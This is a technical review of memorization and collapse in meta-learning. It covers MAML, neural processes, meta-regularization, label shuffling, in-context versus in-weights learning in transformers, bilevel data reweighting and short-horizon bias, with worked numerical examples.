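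For the 50 training objects, the picture x determines the label y, so I(y; D | x) is zero and the support set D is, strictly speaking, a distractor. The support set becomes informative only when the object is new, and by then the model has learned to ignore it.

Yin and colleagues also imagine a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the support set is the patient's record of responses to earlier drugs. The system could memorize its training patients and ignore the records. With new patients it would do about as well as an ordinary model trained on everyone's pooled data, so the designers might not notice the fault. They also couldn't make these tasks mutually exclusive by assigning drugs to symptoms at random, because the system has to learn how drugs and symptoms are related.

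### How the support set drops out

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, adapts by gradient descent. It begins every task with the same learned parameters θ and takes one or more steps that reduce the loss L on the support set:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; D),

where α is the step size. If θ already solves all the training tasks, the loss on D is close to zero and so is its gradient. With a squared error, a model whose predictions are off by 0.01 takes a step roughly a hundredth as long as one whose predictions are off by 1. The inner loop still runs, but θ′ is almost the same as θ. On a new object the errors are large and the steps get longer again, so even a MAML model that has memorized its training tasks makes some use of a new support set. The trouble is that it starts from a θ that training never prepared for fast adaptation.

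A conditional neural process takes no gradient steps on a new task. One network converts the support examples into a summary, and another predicts the answer from the summary and the query. If the second network can reach a low training loss from the query alone, training doesn't require it to use the summary. The summary of a new task may then contain everything needed for the prediction, but the second network hasn't learned to use it. Memorization should therefore hurt neural processes more than MAML, which does take gradient steps on the new task.

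A test with sine curves supports this. Each task was a curve y = A sin(u) with a little noise, and the learner had to predict y from u after seeing some points on the curve. During training, the amplitude A took one of 20 values. Both MAML and the neural process learned the task easily until Yin and colleagues added a code to every input that revealed the amplitude. At test time, A could be any number from 0.1 to 4 and the code was random, so the code that had been enough to solve every training task was now a distractor. The neural process still relied on the code and had a mean squared error of 0.91, against about 0.1 with the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose. MAML's error was 0.46. In a second setting of the same test, MAML's error dropped to 0.13, while the neural process's error was 0.92.

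For the pose problem, Yin and colleagues trained on 50 objects and tested on 15 others. Each task had 30 labelled pictures, split evenly between the support and query sets, with angles rescaled to between 0 and 10. On the new objects, MAML's squared error was 5.39 and the neural process's was 8.48. If the angles are spread evenly, always predicting 5 gives an error of 10²/12, or about 8.3, so the neural process had learned nothing it could use on a new object.

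The pose runs ended in either memorization or adaptation, depending on the learning rate, the random starting weights and the randomness of training. The memorizing runs had lower training error, as expected, since a stored reference position is exact and one estimated from 15 pictures is not. By the comparison of training losses described earlier, the problem lies in the objective, so a better optimizer would make memorization more likely. The common practice of keeping the run with the lowest training loss would also favor memorization. Finding out which runs adapt requires testing them on tasks held out of training.

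### Accuracy before the update

With MAML, researchers can easily check for this by testing the model with its initial parameters θ, before it takes any steps on the support set. If the tasks require the support set, this pre-update accuracy should be no better than chance, even on training tasks.

Yin and colleagues used the measure on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each task was 20-way 1-shot, meaning it had one example of each of 20 characters. Each character kept the same label, a number from 1 to 20, throughout training. MAML's pre-update accuracy on the training tasks was 99.2%, so adaptation could add at most 0.8 points. On new characters, its accuracy after adaptation was 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. The regularized version had a pre-update accuracy of 5.0% and scored 83.3% on new characters.

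A low pre-update accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to learn. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with five examples of each of five classes, plain MAML's pre-update accuracy was 21.0%, about chance. Its test accuracy was only 41.6%, compared with 53.8% for the regularized version. The plain model must have been using the support set during training, so its problem was learner overfitting, not memorization. Averages across runs can also be misleading. With five examples per character on Omniglot, plain MAML's pre-update accuracy averaged 45.1% with a standard deviation of 38.9 points, which suggests that some runs memorized and others did not.

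### Limiting what the model can store

Memorization drives I(ŷ; D | x, θ) to zero, where ŷ is the prediction. To counter this, Yin and colleagues restrict the sources of the answer other than D, a method they call meta-regularization. Training the model directly to make I(ŷ; D | x, θ) large would take too much computation, because it would require averaging the predictions for each query over all possible support sets.

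Their first version places a noisy code z between the query and the prediction, so that the last part of the network sees z and the support set but never x itself. With θ left out of the notation, the argument is

I(ŷ; D | z) ≥ I(ŷ; x | z) ≥ I(ŷ; x) − I(x; z).

The first step holds because the network receives x only through z. If the prediction is still related to x once z is known, that relation must come through D, which is from the same task as the query. The second step follows from the chain rule for mutual information after dropping a nonnegative term. For example, if accurate predictions share 4 bits with the queries and z carries only 1 bit, at least 3 bits must come from the support set.

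The training objective is therefore the usual loss plus β times a penalty on the information in z. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of z for a given query is from a standard bell curve. Its average is never smaller than I(x; z), so keeping the average low keeps I(x; z) low.

A network can avoid this penalty by computing the memorized answer before the bottleneck and storing only that answer in z. A class number from 1 to 20 takes only 4.3 bits, however much computation went into finding it. I(ŷ; x) and I(x; z) are then equal, so their difference is zero and the inequality holds even if the network uses no information from the support set. Yin and colleagues suspect that this happened in the pose experiments, where the penalty on activations prevented memorization at some learning rates but not at others.

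Their second version limits the information in the weights. Each penalized weight becomes a random number drawn from a bell curve whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the network learns, and it adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the penalty, again multiplied by β. A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and costs nothing. A weight of 1 that the network holds to a precision of 0.1 costs 2.3 nats, so a thousand such weights cost 2,300. The class number in z cost 3 nats (the same 4.3 bits in natural-log units). Storing the answer in z no longer helps, because the expensive part is the function that recognizes 50 objects and recalls their reference positions. The penalty applies only to weights that the support set doesn't change, such as those of the network that first processes the picture. The adaptation itself can be as complex as it needs to be.

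The model still memorizes if β is too small, but if β is too large, the weights that process the picture become so noisy that the model can't determine an object's orientation even with a good support set. In the pose experiments, test error was high when β was very small or very large and low in between, so β has to be chosen on held-out tasks.

Yin and colleagues also derive a bound on the error for new tasks. With n training tasks and K query examples in each, the error exceeds the training error by at most

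(√(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1)))) · √(KL + ln(n(K + 1)/δ)),

with probability 1 − δ, where KL is the total penalty on the weights and errors lie between 0 and 1. The formula explains why a smaller penalty should help, but it gives no guarantee at this scale. For 50 objects, 15 query pictures and δ = 0.05, the added term falls below 1 only if KL is under about 2.2 nats, less than the cost of that one weight.

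The measured gains from penalizing the weights were nevertheless large:

| Test | Plain | Regularized weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, MAML (error) | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Sine curves, neural process (error) | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Pose, MAML (error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Pose, neural process (error) | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot (accuracy) | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot (accuracy) | 26.3% | 43.6% |

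Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes large weights throughout the network, only reduced the neural process's pose error from 8.48 to 6.86. The Mini-ImageNet result is less impressive than it looks, since giving each photograph the label of its nearest labelled example achieved 41.1% accuracy.

The pose result for MAML also needs a correction. Rajendran and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the error of 2.26, even with the published code and settings that the original team suggested by email, though they allow that another setting may have been wrong. They also found that weight decay had worsened the plain MAML model's results. Removing it cut the error from 5.39 to 3.74, about half of the reported improvement. The Omniglot gap is much too wide for a similar explanation, but its size depends on the set-up. Rajendran and colleagues got 98.1% from plain MAML even with fixed labels when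 they used five characters per task instead of 20 and stopped training at the best validation score.

### Labels that can't be memorized

Renumbering the classes at random in every task removes the memorizing solution. Most few-shot image benchmarks had always done this, which is one reason the problem went unnoticed for so long. To measure how much renumbering improved benchmark scores, Rajendran and colleagues divided the Mini-ImageNet training classes into fixed groups of five and gave each class a permanent number. MAML then scored 30.2% on new classes with one example of each. Shuffling the numbers within each group raised the score to 42.7%, and forming new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from shuffling the numbers, and the rest from the greater variety of tasks.

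Two other methods, prototypical networks and matching networks, gained nothing from shuffling within groups. They classify a picture by its similarity to the labelled examples, so the order of the numbers doesn't affect them. But they improved by 4.7 and 6.0 points when the groups themselves varied.

Numbers on a scale can't be shuffled like class labels, but a designer can add the same random offset to every label in a task. Rajendran and colleagues call this meta-augmentation. Suppose the pose labels run from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning a full turn, and each task receives an offset of 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5. A picture of the sofa originally labeled 3 is now labeled 3, 5.5, 8 or 0.5, depending on the task, and nothing in the picture shows which. A memorizing model can do no better than answer 4.25, the average of the four, which gives an average squared error of 7.8.

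The learner can resolve the uncertainty from the support set. Suppose the support set contains a picture of the same sofa with an original label of 1, and the task's offset is 5, so the learner sees the label 6. The query picture shows the sofa turned 2 units further, so the answer is 8. The offset has to be the same in the support and query sets. If each picture had its own offset, the learner could infer nothing about the query from the support set, and the labels would just be noisy.

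In terms of entropy, if ε is the offset and Y′ the new label,

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε),

provided that each combination of offset, input and old label produces a different pair of input and new label. Four equally likely offsets add 2 bits, and the learner has to get at least that much from the support set. Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating or cropping a photograph without changing its label, adds nothing to H(Y | X) and leaves memorization as easy as before.

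The theorem guarantees that the support set is of some use in training, but the network may use it in a way that doesn't generalize. It could memorize that the support picture's original label was 1, infer that the offset is 5, and add 5 to the 3 it memorized for the query. It would then get every training task right but fail on a new sofa. In practice, the offsets cut MAML's pose error from 3.74 to 2.34 when no weight decay was used. Too much randomness was harmful, though. With offsets drawn from a continuous range, MAML couldn't fit even its training tasks. It did best with only two offsets, while the version with random weights did best with four. The lowest error came from using four offsets and random weights with β set to zero, which removes the information penalty.

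*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) regularizes the adapted parameters instead of changing the labels. When MAML memorizes, its adapted parameters θ′ are nearly the same for every task. The paper adds a regularization term that pushes the parameters of different tasks apart, relative to how different the tasks are. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, this raised accuracy from 22.5% to 58.4%.

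The evidence for this method is weaker. The standard deviations were 16 and 14 points, and 58.4% was the best result from six settings, with the other five scoring between 24% and 42%. One of the hyperparameters varied was a target ratio η, but in the published formula for MAML η is an added constant, which can't influence training. Either the code differed from the formula or the differences between those runs were noise. Distance between parameters is also an indirect measure, since a network can change many weights without changing its answers. In a second type of model, which reads the support set with a recurrent network, the penalty raised 5-way accuracy from 23% to 59%, above the 45% from label shuffling. With ten classes, the penalty reached 26% and label shuffling reached 32%.

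### Examples in a prompt

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. The examples serve as the support set, and the question that follows them is the query. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored during training, and a model that does only this has memorized in the sense of Yin and colleagues. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) separates the two kinds of learning by replacing the learned vectors for certain words with random ones. A random vector holds no stored knowledge, so a model that still completes the task must be using the structure of the prompt.

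In 2022 a group led by Stephanie Chan found that transformers learn to use the prompt when their training data has many rare classes and much variation within each class. A year later, Singh and co-workers reported that the ability can disappear again with further training. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain both findings with a model that mixes two predictors,

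f = αg + (1 − α)h,

where g sees only the query, h copies labels from the examples in the prompt, and the gate α shifts towards whichever has the lower error on a given input. The error of g keeps falling as examples of a class accumulate. The error of h has a floor, which depends on how many of the examples in the prompt are distractors.

With ten classes and eight examples in the prompt, their bounds imply that stored knowledge becomes more accurate than the prompt examples after a few dozen training examples of a class if seven of the eight are distractors. With only one distractor, it takes about 2,000. Distractors therefore make a transformer more likely to ignore all its examples, including the relevant ones. Chan and colleagues trained small transformers with four examples in the prompt and found that the networks did not learn to use the prompt at all when too few of the examples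 were relevant.

They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live, one of which taught it that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Before fine-tuning, the model always answered "Kjheergg" when the prompt stated that Kaitlyn lived in the invented city Kjheergg. Afterwards it sometimes gave the memorized city instead, and even when it didn't, the memorized answer had become more likely.

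The strategy that replaces in-context learning may still use part of the prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on prompts with two labelled characters, one of which always belonged to the same class as the query. Each class kept a fixed label, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. To tell which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training the networks followed the swapped labels. Later they gave the label they had stored, but only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. They had learned to use the prompt as a list of possible answers and to ignore which label belonged to which character. Their answers still depended on the prompt, so this was not complete memorization, and a test that simply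 removed the examples would miss the fault.

The same experiments suggest that label shuffling has a drawback. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels from the start, so that only in-context learning could work, the networks plateaued and learned very slowly. With fixed labels, in-context learning appeared quickly, because it shares its second layer with the strategy that later displaces it. Copying that layer from a trained network ended the plateau. Preventing memorization may therefore also remove a route to in-context learning. Making the matching example in the prompt identical to the query image worked better, and in-context learning both appeared and lasted.

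Training on more varied tasks can also shorten such plateaus. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which transformers learned faster from a mixture of linear, quadratic and other regression problems than from any single kind.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines how many different tasks a transformer needs before it stops memorizing them. The tasks are urns that hold coloured balls in different proportions, and the transformer sees a series of draws and predicts the next ball. It can work out which training urn the draws come from and recall that urn's proportions, or it can estimate the proportions from the draws themselves, which also works for a new urn. Wurgaft and colleagues call the first strategy "memorizing", a weaker sense of the word than that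 of Yin and colleagues, because the model has to read the draws to recognize the urn.

Memorizing gives a lower training loss than the general strategy, but it takes more information to describe, and the amount grows with the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training trades off loss against description length, much as in the earlier description-length account. With three fitted constants, their formula predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training almost perfectly. More tasks favored the general strategy, and longer training favored memorizing. Their account supports meta-regularization's premise that memorizing solutions are more complex.

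In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) quantified these transitions in networks trained to predict sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to recognize those chains, while networks trained on more learned to estimate the transition frequencies from the sequence, a method that works for any chain. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, however, networks trained for long enough later memorized the chains instead. The time this takes grows as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it should be about 100 times longer with 6,400 chains than with 1,000.

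Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits inside the network. Whichever circuit predicts well first receives most of the subsequent training, leaving little for the other. When they slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing the network or the data, the threshold roughly doubled. A trade-off between loss and complexity can't easily explain this, since neither had changed. When they gave the network the identity of each sequence's chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. This closely resembles the amplitude code in the sine-curve test, and it suggests that training on many more tasks can offset the effect of revealing each task's identity. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some developed the general circuit early and others never did.

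How much the training tasks differ from each other matters as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, varying both factors. Depending on the combination, some models used only stored knowledge, and others learned from the prompt but failed on tasks unlike those in training.

A similar problem arises when language models are fine-tuned to follow instructions, because many training questions can be answered without reading the text supplied with them. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that instructions that depend on such text were rare in all three datasets it examined, and argues that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. Marking the context-dependent examples with a special symbol during fine-tuning improved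 performance on tasks that require reading. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on stored knowledge. The proposed remedy is to train on passages that contradict what the model knows. This serves the same purpose as shuffling labels, because the stored answer is now wrong and only the passage gives the right one.

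A model can also combine stored knowledge with the prompt. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then gives Italy, the model has to take the answer from its weights, but the examples are still useful because they show that the task is to name capitals. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer with a built-in store of facts can learn to use a prompt this way from very few training examples.

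When a model's memory conflicts with its prompt, the right choice between them depends on the situation. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned that Argentina were football world champions, which stopped being true after the 2026 final. If the prompt reports that Spain won, the model should use that information, but it should not rely on a false statement inserted by an attacker. Further training after the initial phase made some model families rely more on memory and others less. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose also changed how much the models relied on memory.

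## Meta-learned weights that discard the training data

A meta-learner can also learn how much weight to give each training example. The few-shot model of Ren and colleagues does this for unlabelled images, and later systems do it for entire training sets. The outer loop adjusts the weights and scores the model trained with them. If every weight is zero, the inner loop learns nothing, and the score is whatever the model can achieve without the data.

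### A mask over unlabelled pictures

In the goldfish episode, the masked clustering model of Ren and colleagues, called masked soft k-means, uses the unlabelled pile to refine the average of each class separately. It first measures the squared distance dⱼ from each unlabelled picture j to the class average and divides it by the mean distance over the whole pile:

Dⱼ = dⱼ / mean(d).

A picture with Dⱼ = 1 is at a typical distance, whatever the scale of the representation. A small neural network then receives five statistics of these distances (minimum, maximum, variance, skewness and kurtosis) and predicts a threshold β and a slope γ for the class. The mask value of a picture is

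mⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(Dⱼ − β))),

which is close to 1 well inside the threshold and close to 0 well outside it. The slope determines how sharp the transition is. Finally, the model computes a refined average,

p′ = (Σ h(xᵢ) + Σ zⱼmⱼh(xⱼ)) / (n + Σ zⱼmⱼ),

where h(x) is the representation of picture x. The sums over i cover the n labelled pictures of the class, and the sums over j cover the pile. The number zⱼ is the share of picture j that the model assigns to this class, which is larger the closer the picture is compared with its distance to the other classes. The shares of each picture add up to 1 across the classes, so without a mask every distractor would have to count towards some class.

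Suppose the representation is a single number, with one labelled goldfish at 0 and one labelled shark at 6. The unlabelled examples are a goldfish at 1, a shark at 5 and a distractor at −3. Their squared distances to the goldfish average are 1, 25 and 9, and dividing by the mean of these distances gives 0.09, 2.14 and 0.77. With a threshold of 0.4 and a slope of 10, the mask is 0.96 for the unlabelled goldfish and 0.02 for the distractor. The unlabelled shark's share in the goldfish class is almost zero even without the mask. The refined average is 0.45, close to the 0.5 that the two goldfish alone would give. Without the mask it would be −0.67.

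If every mⱼ is zero, the sums over the pile vanish and p′ equals the average of the labelled pictures, as in an ordinary supervised model trained without the pile. The network can get very close to this, since no mask value exceeds 0.00005 when β = −1 and γ = 10. Masking out the pile is therefore safe but gains nothing from it. The outer loss is the classification error on the query set, with no penalty for keeping a picture, so keeping pictures lowers the loss whenever the useful ones improve the averages.

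The results show that the mask stayed open. The table gives accuracy in percent. One data set, tieredImageNet, has 608 classes of photographs, and its test classes come from different broad categories than its training classes.

| Test | Labelled pictures only | No mask, with distractors | Mask, with distractors | Mask, no distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 1 example | 94.6 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
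| Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | 43.6 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples | 59.1 | 63.6 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| tieredImageNet, 1 example | 46.5 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| tieredImageNet, 5 examples | 66.2 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

A model whose mask excluded every unlabelled picture throughout training and testing would match the results for labelled pictures only. With distractors among the unlabelled pictures, the masked model beat those results by 2.7 to 5.4 points. On tieredImageNet, accuracy also rose as the number of unlabelled pictures grew from 0 to 25 per class, which would not happen if the mask excluded them all.

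The evidence that the mask picked out the right pictures is weaker, although it clearly did so on Omniglot. There, the masked model scored 2.3 points higher than the unmasked one, and the mask values formed two groups, which Ren and colleagues match to distractors and useful pictures. On Mini-ImageNet, the two models scored about the same with one example per class, and the unmasked model scored slightly higher with five. A mask that let nearly everything through could have produced the Mini-ImageNet scores.

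### Learned weights as a two-level problem

Other systems learn a weight for every training example. Suppose a designer has a large, messy training set and a small set of examples like those the model will be used on. Each training example i has a loss ℓᵢ(θ) and a weight wᵢ. Choosing the weights is a bilevel problem. At the inner level, training finds the parameters θ*(w) that minimize the weighted sum Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ). At the outer level, the designer looks for the weights w that minimize F(θ*(w)), where F is the average loss on the small set.

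A learner that only minimizes Σ wᵢℓᵢ can do so trivially by setting every weight to zero. The outer level removes this solution. With all weights at zero, the inner level would have nothing to minimize, so in practice the model would keep its initial parameters and F would be the loss of an untrained model. Most methods also require the weights to sum to one, so they can't all be zero.

Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, describe the ideal weights with unlimited data. If both levels use the same loss and the training set covers everything in the test set, one optimal weighting is each example's frequency in the test set divided by its frequency in the training set. For example, if 10% of the training pictures and all of the test pictures show dogs, and the dogs are of the same kinds in both sets, the weighting should give every other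 picture a weight of zero but keep all the dogs, each at ten times the average weight.

### How weights that sum to one become sparse

Finding θ*(w) exactly means retraining the model after every change to the weights, which takes too much computation for large models. Practical methods therefore update the model and the weights together, a few steps at a time. Ivanova and Ablin show that this can reduce nearly all the weights to zero, including those of useful examples.

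The main example is a regression problem with two groups of training points. Each group follows its own linear rule, and the test points come from only one of them. With equal weights, the fitted line matches neither group well. The best weights are equal within the relevant group and zero in the other. The problem is simple enough that the model can be refit exactly after each change to the weights, and this produces nearly the best weights. Updating the model and the weights together leaves only a few points with any weight, and the model estimates the rule less accurately.

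The cause is the way the weights change. Each example has a score,

sᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ · H⁻¹∇F,

where ∇ℓᵢ and ∇F are the gradients of the example's loss and of the test loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The score is positive if training on the example would also reduce the test loss. At each step, the method multiplies wᵢ by exp(ηsᵢ), where η is the learning rate for the weights, and then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

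Suppose the model hardly changes while the example weights are being updated, and two equally clean examples have scores of 1.0 and 0.9. With η = 0.1, the ratio between their weights grows by a factor of exp(0.01) at each step. After 1,000 steps, the first example has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. If the model instead refits after each weight update, it soon gets close to the right rule, ∇F becomes small, and all the scores shrink before such differences add up.

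The outcome therefore depends on how fast the model learns relative to how fast the weights change. Ivanova and Ablin prove that when the model learns much faster than the weights change, the process follows the exact method. When the weights change much faster, the model effectively trains on whatever sparse selection the weights have settled on. If the weights settle, at most p of them are generally nonzero, where p is the number of model parameters. In the regression problem p is 2, so at most two points would keep any weight. Some simulated runs oscillated and never seemed to settle.

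The limit on nonzero weights has little bearing on large models, because it is useful only when there are more examples than parameters, and the proofs assume a training loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have. But the collapse can also leave far fewer nonzero weights than the limit allows. Ivanova and Ablin trained a linear classifier on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits, 90% of them with wrong labels. The classifier has about 7,840 parameters, so the limit allows nearly every picture to keep some weight, but at the most extreme settings only one picture did.

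The ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's determined the result. When this ratio was too low, the weights had barely changed by the end of training, and accuracy was around 10%. Between 0.1 and 100, the method found the correctly labelled pictures and was nearly as accurate as a model trained on those 800 alone. At higher ratios, the weights became extremely sparse and accuracy fell. Ivanova and Ablin recommend a small learning rate for the weights, but training took about 1,000 times longer at a ratio of 0.1 than at 100.

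Accuracy can hide the collapse. Even with all the weight on one picture, the classifier was much better than a model trained only on that picture, because it had learned from the others before they lost their weight. Ivanova and Ablin therefore also track the entropy of the weights, −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, which is ln k when k examples share the weight equally. It is 9.0 for all 8,000 pictures, 6.7 for the 800 good ones and zero for a single picture. They give a reference value of about 0.9 for the perfect weighting, but the formula behind it appears to be a mistake. An entropy of 0.9 corresponds to only two or three pictures, so anyone using that value as a target could mistake a collapse for success.

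Requiring the weights to sum to one thus rules out selecting nothing but allows selecting a single training point. Changing how the method enforces the sum doesn't solve the problem. In a version with 500 training points, Ivanova and Ablin computed the weights from unrestricted numbers, which they trained by ordinary gradient descent. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the weights picked out the relevant group, and a model fully trained with them would have done well. But the actual model had not yet converged, and by the time it did, the weights were sparse. Since the exact method finds better weights for the same outer loss, the problem comes mainly from the training procedure rather than the objective.

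### Looking only a few steps ahead

Even if the outer loop restarts the model from scratch for every adjustment, training the model to the end each time is rarely practical, so the loop usually scores it after a few steps. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, show that a meta-learner scored this way chooses learning rates that are far too small, which they call short-horizon bias. This is relevant to masks because, in plain gradient descent, multiplying every example's weight by some number has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that number, so masking out the whole training set is equivalent to setting the learning rate to zero.

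The bias appears in a problem with only two parameters, a simplified version of the one that Wu and colleagues analyse. Let the loss be

L = ½(θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²).

The loss is steep in the direction of θ₁ and shallow in the direction of θ₂. Suppose that θ₁ is already at its best value, 0, while θ₂ is 10, so the loss is 0.5. Training on small batches of data makes gradients noisy, so let each measured gradient for θ₁ contain random noise with a variance of 1. After one step with learning rate α, the expected loss is

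½α² + ½(1 − 0.01α)².

The first term is the harm from the noise, and the second is the loss remaining in the shallow direction. Their sum is lowest at a learning rate of α ≈ 0.01, which reduces the loss by only 0.00005. Setting α = 1 would raise the loss to 0.99, so a meta-learner trained on the loss after one step will not learn this value.

Over 400 steps the ranking reverses. Choosing the best learning rate for each next step, 400 times in a row, leaves a loss of about 0.44 because θ₂ has hardly moved. A learning rate of 1 for the first 300 steps shrinks θ₂ by 1% per step, from 10 to about 0.5, though the noise in θ₁ keeps the loss above 0.5 the whole time. Lowering the rate to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on over the last 100 steps averages out the noise and brings the final loss to about 0.006. The benefit of the high learning rate shows up in the loss only after the rate is lowered, and a short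 horizon ends before then.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 parameters and 250 steps. The final loss was 63.86 when they chose the learning rate and momentum (the share of each step carried over to the next) by looking only one step ahead, 42.19 with the best fixed values, and 4.25 when they planned for all 250 steps. They also fitted learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 training steps, the loss with a schedule chosen for its results at 100 steps was more than 1,000 times that with a schedule chosen for its results at 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller.

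The bias arises only with both noise and directions of unequal steepness. Without noise, the best learning rate for a single step in the two-parameter example is 100, which solves the problem in that step. More generally, choosing both learning rate and momentum one step ahead is optimal for noise-free quadratic losses. If all directions are equally steep and equally noisy, choosing the learning rate one step ahead is also optimal, at least without momentum. But removing the noise only from the look-ahead doesn't help. When Wu and colleagues did this by reusing one batch of data for all five look-ahead steps, the learning rates became so large that training was unstable.

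The bias is also not a problem for few-shot learning. If a model will take only five steps on a new task, a meta-objective that scores it after five steps measures its performance at the point where training will stop. The bias is a concern when designers learn weights over short runs and then use them in long ones.

Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, reply that the bias need not affect other meta-learned quantities. Their method adjusts how a network pre-trains on a large general data set before it trains on the target task. It updates the meta-learned quantities after every ten pre-training steps, and they report that short horizons were not a significant concern in their tests. In one test, some pre-training pictures had wrong labels, and a small network learned to weight each picture. It gave correctly labelled pictures more than 100 times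 the weight of mislabelled ones.

Another experiment shows more directly that the weights did not all go to zero. Raghu and colleagues pre-trained a network to predict 5,000 protein functions and learned a separate weight for each function. Each weight could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and their sum was not fixed, so all of them could have gone to zero. Pre-training would then have had no effect, and the network should have scored the same as one without pre-training. On the final task, where chance is 50, the network without pre-training scored 66.6, compared with 74.7 for pre-training with equal weights and 78.6 with learned weights.

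The method may avoid the bias because it computes its gradients as if pre-training had reached the minimum of the weighted loss. Halving all the weights doesn't move that minimum, so the outer gradient doesn't push them down together. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, the method can't tune the learning rate of pre-training. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues. A short horizon can be good enough for deciding which data to weight more heavily and still be misleading about how much to learn overall.

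### Which words to learn from

The same problem arises when language models have to absorb new documents. In *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary fine-tuning on a stream of recent articles barely improved a model's ability to answer questions about them. They suspect that uninformative words influence the training more than informative ones do. Suppose an article says that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak and begins the next sentence with "Reports". An outdated model may find the name fairly predictable, because Sunak was already well known. The first word of a sentence is hard to predict, so "Reports" would cause a larger loss and a larger change to the model.

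Their system, CaMeLS, trains a small language model to assign a weight to each token (a word or part of a word) in a document. In the inner loop, another model takes a gradient step on the weighted loss for each of six documents. The outer loss is

−ln p(answer | question) + 0.1 · K,

where p is the updated model's probability of the correct answer to a question about a document. K measures how much the updates changed the model's predictions on unrelated web text.

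Hu and colleagues don't discuss all-zero weights, but the formula determines the score such weights would get. The updates would change nothing, so K would be zero and the outer loss would equal the original model's. If that model gives the right answer a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.00. Updates that raise the probability to 20% reduce the first term by 1.39, to 1.61, so they beat all-zero weights as long as K is below 13.9.

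The formula also implies that all-zero weights are rarely optimal. If all the weights are tiny and proportional to ε, the gain on the question is roughly proportional to ε and K is roughly proportional to ε², so the gain exceeds K when ε is small enough. A small update is therefore better than none whenever learning from at least one token would help with the question. A fixed penalty for each token would not guarantee this, because it could exceed the gain however small the weights were.

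The weights CaMeLS learned were mostly near zero, with a separate group of high values, most often for proper nouns and numbers. CaMeLS improved answers on three data sets and for models of up to 6 billion parameters, more than 70 times the size of the one used in meta-training. All-zero weights would have produced no improvement. Rounding each weight to the highest or lowest value worsened the results only slightly, so most of the benefit comes from choosing which tokens to learn from. That choice depends on context, since giving every token the average weight for its part of speech worked little or no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

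All the methods Hu and colleagues tested gradually lost accuracy on unrelated questions. Zero weights would have prevented this loss, so a very large penalty on K would push the weights towards zero.

### Facts among distractor facts

*RECKONING* (Chen, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which the relevant facts are mixed with distractors. A model receives short facts and rules, such as "Harry is nice" and "If someone is nice, then they are round", and has to decide whether a statement like "Harry is red" is true, false or unknown. The inner loop stores the facts and rules in the model's weights by taking a few gradient steps on them. The model then sees only the question. "Charlie is white" is a distractor for this question, though it may be relevant to another question about the same facts and rules.

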